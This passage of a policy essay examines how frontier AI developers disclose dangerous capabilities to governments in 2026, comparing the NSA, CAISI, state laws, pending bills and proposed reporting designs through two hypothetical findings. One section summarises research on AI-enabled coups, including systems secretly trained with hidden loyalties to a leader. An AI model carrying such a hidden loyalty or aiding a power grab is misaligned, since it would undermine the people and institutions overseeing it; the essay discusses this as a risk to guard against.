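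The encryption findings fit the argument much better, because the NSA asked for a pause and drafted rules in direct response to what the companies had disclosed. So there is one fairly clear case in which a secret disclosure gave the government influence over research, and none in which it led to ownership.

The steps can also be reversed, as the government showed when it lifted the export controls after 18 days. But each step makes the next one easier. A government that already approves a company's customers and clears its researchers would have less to change if it took over the company.

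### The proposed stake in OpenAI

Reports that the government might own part of OpenAI began in early June, when Chen's *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* (2026) noted that the details were not final. The *Financial Times* gave a fuller account on July 2. Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) and NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) both relied on that account, so they do not confirm it independently. All these stories describe talks rather than an agreement.

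Under the proposal, leading American AI companies would each put 5% of their shares into a public fund. The fund might resemble Alaska's, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. Investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, so its 5% would be worth $42.6 billion. The plan would probably need an act of Congress, and it was unclear whether OpenAI's rivals supported it.

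A 5% government stake in OpenAI would not be nationalization, because a 5% shareholder cannot run a company. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, promoted the stake as a way to share AI's profits with the public. The government already owns about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, under terms that give it no board seat or special right to information. A similar stake in OpenAI would not by itself give officials any information about the company's models.

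A public stake in an AI developer would give the government a financial reason to protect the company. If officials withdrew a dangerous model and OpenAI's value fell by a tenth, the public fund would lose about $4.3 billion. Officials would probably make the right decision in an emergency, but in a doubtful case they would be more tempted to wait for more evidence. A stake in only one developer would be worse, because the government would then be testing the products of that developer's competitors.

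### Forecasts of a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who wanted AI's key technical insights kept secret, also predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the US government would have some form of project to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He thought it absurd that the government would leave such a weapon to a start-up. He suggested that the government could do this without buying the AI companies, which might work for the Defense Department as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with the government and the large cloud providers.

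Aschenbrenner's main reason was security: he thought only the government could protect the companies' secrets from China. He also argued that such power would be safer under a military chain of command, with courts and Congress above it, than in a private company controlled by its chief executive.

Part of this forecast has held up well. Officials in Washington have become much more worried about AI, and the NSA's draft rules on clearances resemble what Aschenbrenner recommended. But at the end of 2026 the leading developers were still competing private companies, and two were preparing to go public.

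The research group Convergence Analysis made a forecast closer to these events in *Soft Nationalization* (2024). It argued that the government probably would not take over the companies, because it could get the control it wanted through many smaller measures, such as security requirements, export rules and supervision of research. Officials could add these one at a time as they became more worried.

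Soft nationalization, such as a phone call asking a company to delay a model, is harder for Congress to stop than outright nationalization because it doesn't require a vote. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a wartime strike, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress. A president who wanted to seize an AI company would face the same obstacle, and the Constitution would require fair compensation. At its March valuation, OpenAI alone would cost $852 billion, so Congress would have to debate the purchase openly.

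Nuclear energy is the closest American precedent for full state ownership. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the government the owner of practically all nuclear material and the plants that produced it. The act put a civilian commission in charge, and the Energy Department later inherited the commission's weapons work. Congress also created a joint committee of 18 members and required the commission to keep it "fully and currently informed." That committee knew far more about the government's reactors and bombs than any committee in 2026 knew about frontier models. State ownership can therefore leave legislators better informed if the law requires officials to report to them.

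### Exclusive knowledge and coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines a more extreme danger. People who seize power have always needed soldiers, officials and police, who could refuse to obey. If AI systems can replace them, a very small group might be able to seize power alone.

The paper identifies three sources of this risk. AI systems could be openly loyal to one leader instead of to the law. Someone could secretly train loyalty into a system that others then rely on. Or a few people could have exclusive access to abilities that help in a coup, such as hacking, planning or designing weapons. The conspirators might be heads of government, military officers or executives of an AI company.

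The choice of recipient most directly affects exclusive access. When a company tells nobody what its new model can do, only its leaders know. Telling only the NSA is an improvement, but the company's leaders and the NSA could then cooperate against everyone else. A committee that knows a model can break into military networks can ask who is allowed to use it, even without having access to it.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers share information about their models' abilities, the instructions the models follow and how the companies use their computing power. They also want several independent bodies to have access to powerful systems, so that legislators and courts can keep up with the executive. They recommend that governments write rules against using AI for a coup into their own contracts, and that outside experts check important models for hidden loyalties.

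The Manhattan Project shows how completely a government can keep its own leaders uninformed. In 1943 Truman, then a senator investigating wasteful military spending, asked about the project's factories, and the secretary of war persuaded him to drop the matter. He was vice president for nearly three months without learning what they made, and he received a full briefing on the atomic bomb only on April 25, 1945, almost two weeks after becoming president. Ordinary wartime secrecy kept him uninformed without anyone plotting against him, and it would also have been enough to hide a plot.

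The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would give Congress regular reports on what the models can do, which would make a secret advantage harder to keep. But it would also let the energy secretary, whom the president can fire at will, collect the weights of every leading model. Giving several bodies supervised access while the companies kept the weights would carry less risk. The danger of leaks is also a reason to share general facts about a model's abilities more widely than its weights.

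### The arguments for more state control

Some people who worry about catastrophe want the government to take a larger role. Private companies race because each fears that a rival will get ahead, whereas a single public project could slow down to test a dangerous model without losing customers. It could also have military-grade security. People who want to stop superintelligence have another reason to favor state control, because only a government can enforce a halt.

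Others appeal to democratic accountability. Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." Lin found no evidence that the company had sought anything beyond its two limits on use, but it is still fair to ask who should decide, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei or Altman. The answer depends a good deal on whether Congress and the courts can find out what the government does with the models, because voters and judges cannot correct what they do not know about.

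In a separate 2024 essay, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Hadshar and Davidson weighed these arguments and opposed a single project. They were unsure whether merging the companies would slow the race or improve security, since a huge national project might alarm China and attract more determined spies. But they thought a merger would clearly concentrate power, because it would remove rival developers who can check one another's claims and give the government a choice.

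Early disclosure might also make a sudden takeover less likely. A government that first hears of a dangerous ability during a crisis may seize whatever it can, while one that has followed the models for years has had time to prepare milder measures, such as warning hospitals or asking for a staged release.

The events of June 2026 give this idea only modest support. Officials who had seen GPT-5.6 in advance only limited its release, but they forced Fable offline even though government testers had examined it before launch. Those testers did not make the decision, so the earlier disclosure did little to reassure the officials who did.

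## One disclosure followed through every channel

The cases of 2026 are hard to compare because Mythos, GPT-5.6 and the encryption findings posed different dangers and reached the government by different routes. This section follows the same two hypothetical disclosures through every channel to make the differences between channels easier to see.

### Two invented findings

This example follows a hypothetical large American developer in 2027, after New York's law has taken effect. On day 0, its testers confirm that an unreleased model can find hundreds of serious flaws in widely used software. The company plans to give the model to selected American banks and hospitals on day 45 and to sell it to everyone, including Europeans, on day 60.

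On the same day, managers conclude that another model has sped up the company's own AI research so much that a year's progress now takes about four months. Only staff use this model, and the company has no plans to release it. Governments would still want to know, because the company's next models could arrive much sooner than outsiders expect.

Neither model has harmed anyone or escaped control. The company has just sent its quarterly risk summary to California, and its next summaries to California and New York are due around day 90. The table treats each bill as if Congress had passed it with the text described earlier and its rules were in force.

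| Recipient and channel | When it learns of the flaw-finding model | When it learns of the research speed-up | What it can do | Who hears next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, voluntary agreement | When the company chooses | When the company chooses | Test and advise | Other agencies' testers; the White House |
| White House, phone call | Day 0, if the company calls | Day 0, if the company calls | Have Commerce restrict the model | Whomever the advisers choose |
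| NSA, Executive Order 14409 | Day 15, if the company takes part | Order does not apply | Test and label the model | The officials it must consult |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | When the company chooses | When the company chooses | Test and advise | Ministers; the NCSC |
| EU AI Office | By day 60 | Disputed; no clear deadline | Demand access, restrict, fine | Member states; the public, if it issues a warning |
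| California's Cal OES | No incident report due; public summary by day 45 | About day 90, if the company assessed it as a catastrophic risk | Ask the attorney general to sue over a missing report | For internal-use summaries, only staff who need to know |
| New York's DFS office | No incident report due | About day 90, on the same condition | Write rules, seek penalties | For internal-use summaries, only authorized staff |
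| Commerce, AI Incident Reporting Act | Day 7 | Day 7, if the model can work unprompted | Subpoena records, fine | Ten members of Congress, by day 9 or day 37 |
| Commerce, FRONTIER Act (July text) | No incident report due | No incident report due | Suspend a model if catastrophe is imminent | Four committees, three days after an order |
| Energy Department, Hawley-Blumenthal bill | When the secretary asks | When the secretary asks | Demand code and weights, hold up release | Congress, in a plan updated yearly |
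| Evaluators inside the company, SAFE AI Act draft | Before staff first use the model | Perhaps before, as a forecast | Test; Commerce can block the model | Commerce |
| Congress, under present law | Day 45, from the company's website | No fixed day | Hold hearings, subpoena, legislate | The public, unless the details are secret |

The White House could hear first and act fastest, but only if someone calls. The AI Incident Reporting Act is the quickest of the channels that set a fixed deadline for the company, but even then the ten members of Congress might hear only eight days before the banks got the model.

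California's date comes from a publication requirement that does not involve Cal OES. A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments no later than deployment, according to the law's text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Giving the model to the banks counts as deployment under the law because they will use it rather than merely evaluate it. Anyone could therefore read the summary two weeks before the model's general release.

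That summary might not contain much. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so a company could argue that a tool for human hackers falls outside the definition. The company may also redact details for security reasons, though it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

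### The finding that Executive Order 14409 misses

The order's threshold concerns only advanced cyber capabilities. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the framework that followed also consists of hacking assessments. A model could greatly speed up AI research without scoring high enough on such a test to become a covered frontier model.

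A model that good at research would probably be a strong programmer, so it might cross the hacking threshold anyway. The NSA would then learn about its hacking ability, but the order would give the agency no reason to ask about the company's research. The access period is also a problem because it counts back from the day the developer plans to give the model to trusted partners, and a purely internal model has no such day.

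Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, noticed both gaps on the day of the signing. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* (Rosen and O'Brien), Theo Bearman argued that the designation should take account of a model's ability to accelerate AI research. Joe O'Brien wanted the NSA to consider models that companies never mean to release, and pointed out that a company might keep a model in-house because it was dangerous to sell and useful for research.

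The NSA might still learn about the research model by helping the company with security. The Congressional Research Service notes that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 directs the agency and several departments to help companies secure their data centers and AI technology, possibly through joint testing and research. A model that triples the pace of research would be a likely target for theft, so a company might mention it when asking for protection. But that disclosure would be incidental, and no rule governs what the agency should do with the information.

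State law covers internal use directly but has its own gap. California requires summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, and it defines those risks as help with weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes, and escape from human control. Faster research is not on the list, so it would count only if the company decided that the speed-up made one of those dangers more likely, which is a reasonable but not obvious conclusion. New York also requires quarterly summaries, according to PolicyRisk, and the text on the New York State Senate website similarly ties them to catastrophic risk from internal use.

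In California, an employee's warning could be shared more widely than the company's own account. The onward-sharing clause leaves out internal-use summaries but covers reports from certain employees whom the law protects as whistleblowers. A safety researcher's report of the speed-up might therefore reach Washington, while a summary with the same facts stayed in a restricted file in Sacramento.

The SAFE AI Act draft would put evaluators closest to the research. Until staff began using the model, even those evaluators could only forecast the speed-up, because it appears over weeks or months of work with the model.

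### Who has the skills and staff

Knowing when a recipient hears of a finding is of limited use if nobody there can check it. Two news reports disagree about which agency can. VandeHei wrote in Axios that only the NSA has the skills and personnel to red-team top models and deal with an unexpected encryption crisis. Some of Gold's sources for CNN said CAISI was the only agency properly staffed for testing.

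VandeHei's sentence covers both encryption and testing, and its claim is much better supported for encryption. CAISI has about 30 people and no known code-breaking department, so it could not have handled the encryption findings alone. But it can test top models to some depth. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, about two a month since its first agreements with companies in August 2024.

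The NSA's size doesn't settle the matter either. The tens of thousands of people at Fort Meade include military personnel and contractors doing all sorts of jobs. VandeHei doesn't say how many of them test AI models, and Gold's sources don't give that number for either agency. They may have meant that CAISI had the right specialists and working relationships with developers, which is possible even for a tiny agency.

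Staff size matters for the flaw-finding model. If it reports 1,000 flaws and an analyst needs two hours to confirm each one, the work would take 2,000 hours, or 12 to 13 people working full-time for four weeks. CAISI would have to assign about 40% of its staff to this one model, whereas the NSA could probably find the people. The NSA's secret knowledge and classified networks would help too.

Someone must then get the flaws fixed, and the main candidates are CISA and the Treasury's clearinghouse. Fixing the flaws is the step that protects a hospital, but neither Axios' claim nor CNN's is about it.

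Checking the research speed-up takes fewer people, but they need different skills. Evaluators might give matched research tasks to teams with and without the model, then compare the results with the company's records of past experiments. They would have to know whether the tasks were realistic and whether the gain came from extra computing power rather than the model. CAISI's machine-learning specialists seem better suited to this than code-breakers, if enough of them are still there. The NSA might help most by providing intelligence on whether foreign developers had achieved something similar.

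So each claim is roughly right for some tasks but not for the whole job. In its June letter, Senator Budd's office took roughly this view. It praised the NSA's cybersecurity expertise and CAISI's standing with developers, and asked the White House to let the two work together. CAISI's agreements already allow joint and classified testing, so this would need no new law.

More staff would help both agencies, but probably not quickly. O'Brien warned that hiring and security clearances move "at the speed of bureaucracy" and suggested a reserve of experts who already hold clearances. Bearman doubted that government evaluators alone could keep pace with new models and wanted qualified outside testers to do some of the work.

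### One office to receive, many to act

If no agency can do every task, a government could separate receiving a disclosure from acting on it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, the 2024 proposal by O'Brien and colleagues, would have a single coordinator receive reports and forward them. Each type of danger would have a lead agency and a working group of other agencies, companies and experts, so the coordinator could alert all of them at once.

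The proposal includes a story similar to that of the flaw-finding model. A company discovers partway through training that its model can attack critical infrastructure, and tells the coordinator. The coordinator tells CISA, which verifies the result and alerts the National Security Council. Agencies then use the model to find and fix flaws. When an adversary builds a similar model a year later, its attacks do little damage.

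A year now looks optimistic, since Britain's institute found that open-weight models trail closed ones by only four to seven months at hacking. But the design would save time at the start. The proposal recommends deadlines for developers and cites a 2022 law that gives critical infrastructure operators 72 hours to report cyberattacks. Under the same deadline, the coordinator would hear about the flaw-finding model by day 3, 12 days before the NSA's access could begin under the executive order.

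The research speed-up would be a worse fit, because it falls outside every existing agency's field. It would also rarely have a clear day 0. Research might go 10% faster one quarter and 15% faster the next, without any single result seeming worth reporting. Several experts interviewed for the proposal worried about this kind of gradual change and wanted the government to prepare for continuous monitoring.

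O'Brien and colleagues estimated that the office would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. The office would mostly sort and forward reports, yet its budget would equal 80% of CAISI's yearly appropriation. At 1,000 reports a year, each employee would handle more than one a week, which is manageable if the reports are short but not if each needs a careful technical review.

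The main drawback is an extra step between the company and the people who can fix the problem. If the coordinator misjudges a report or sends it to the wrong group, defenders lose days. The office would also hold many companies' secrets, which makes it attractive to spies, so the proposal would limit it to collecting what it needs to sort each report. Responsibility can also become unclear. Once the coordinator has forwarded a finding, it may assume CISA is acting while CISA waits for the company. Naming a lead agency for each danger reduces this risk, except for dangers that no agency wants to take on.

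### Different facts for different readers

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt and colleagues choose recipients by the type of information being disclosed, rather than starting with a particular office. They would send details of how a company builds and deploys its models only to the government. Information about risks and safety measures would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute reports of their own.

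Kolt and colleagues suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might each take reports in their own field, and that a company might tell only some officials about a dangerous capability. They want recipients to have secure systems, technical competence, the means and legal authority to respond, and independence. By these criteria, the NSA is strong on security but weaker on independence, because it has its own uses for a hacking tool. CAISI has expertise but no authority. The EU's AI Office does have authority, though its technical staff is fairly small.

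The scheme works fairly well for the flaw-finding model. Test results would go to the government, experts and participating rivals, and the rivals could check whether their own models had the same ability. The training methods would go only to the government.

The research model is harder to classify. If the speed-up counts as information about development, only the government learns of it. If it counts as a dangerous capability, competitors learn of it too, and the news might make them race to build the same thing. Kolt and colleagues admit that the categories overlap, and they do not offer a precise boundary. Someone would have to choose the category. The company knows the most about the model, but it would have a commercial reason to keep the news from competitors.

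Splitting information may also prevent any one recipient from seeing the whole danger. A cyber agency might know that the model finds flaws, and another office might know that the company plans a wide release, without either realizing how little time defenders have. The agencies would then need to share what they know, which would bring back some of the delay and leak risk that the split was meant to avoid.

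### Telling two branches on the same day

A law could instead require the company to send the same report to an executive agency and to Congress at the same time. No current bill requires this. If the AI Incident Reporting Act did, the ten members of Congress would know about the flaw-finding model on day 7, without waiting for Commerce to tell them.

Firms that lobby the federal government already file disclosures directly with Congress, through the clerk of the House and the secretary of the Senate. Those filings are public, though, so Congress would need secure storage for AI reports and a rule letting recipients consult technical staff.

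The main advantage of disclosing to both branches is that neither could hide the finding from the other. The president's advisers, for example, could not conceal a capability they hoped to use. Such concealment is also part of the worry about AI-enabled coups. Because a company's own finding is not normally classified, legislators could also receive it before the NSA added secret analysis and restricted who could see the result.

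The more people read a report, the more likely it is to leak. If each reader independently had a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with ten readers and 63% with a hundred. The 1% is invented, but the calculation shows why it matters whether a report goes to four committee leaders or four whole committees.

The company would also face two sets of questions, perhaps from officials who disagree about what they want. In an emergency, each branch might expect the other to act. Congress cannot order a model offline without passing a law, so the statute should explicitly assign the response to the agency and oversight of that response to Congress.

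### One report in three versions

Under another design, everyone gets a report, but the level of detail depends on the audience. The public version states the capability and the main safety measures. A confidential version for regulators, affected software makers and congressional committees adds the test results. A classified version contains whatever would help an attacker or reveal what the government knows.

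On day 45, the public version might say that the flaw-finding model finds serious flaws in common software and that repairs are under way. By then, CISA and the software makers would have had a confidential list of the affected products for several weeks. Only cleared officials would read how the model performed against military networks.

The research speed-up would probably need little classification. The public could learn roughly how much faster the work was going, and regulators could see how the company had measured it and how closely people supervised the model. Technical methods that a foreign developer might copy could be shown only to a few evaluators at the company's offices.

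Three versions take longer to prepare than one, especially if several agencies must approve each sentence. Fixed deadlines would help. The confidential version would be due first, and the public one would follow even if officials were still arguing about the classified part. Careful readers can also learn from omissions. If a public report on hacking leaves out one well-known operating system, attackers may guess that the findings about it were too sensitive to publish.

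The bigger risk is that the public version becomes so bland that it misleads people. California forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a federal law could apply the same rule to each version. But a reader who has only the public version cannot tell whether it fairly reflects the other two. An inspector general, or a few cleared congressional staff, would have to read all three versions and be free to say publicly if they do not match.
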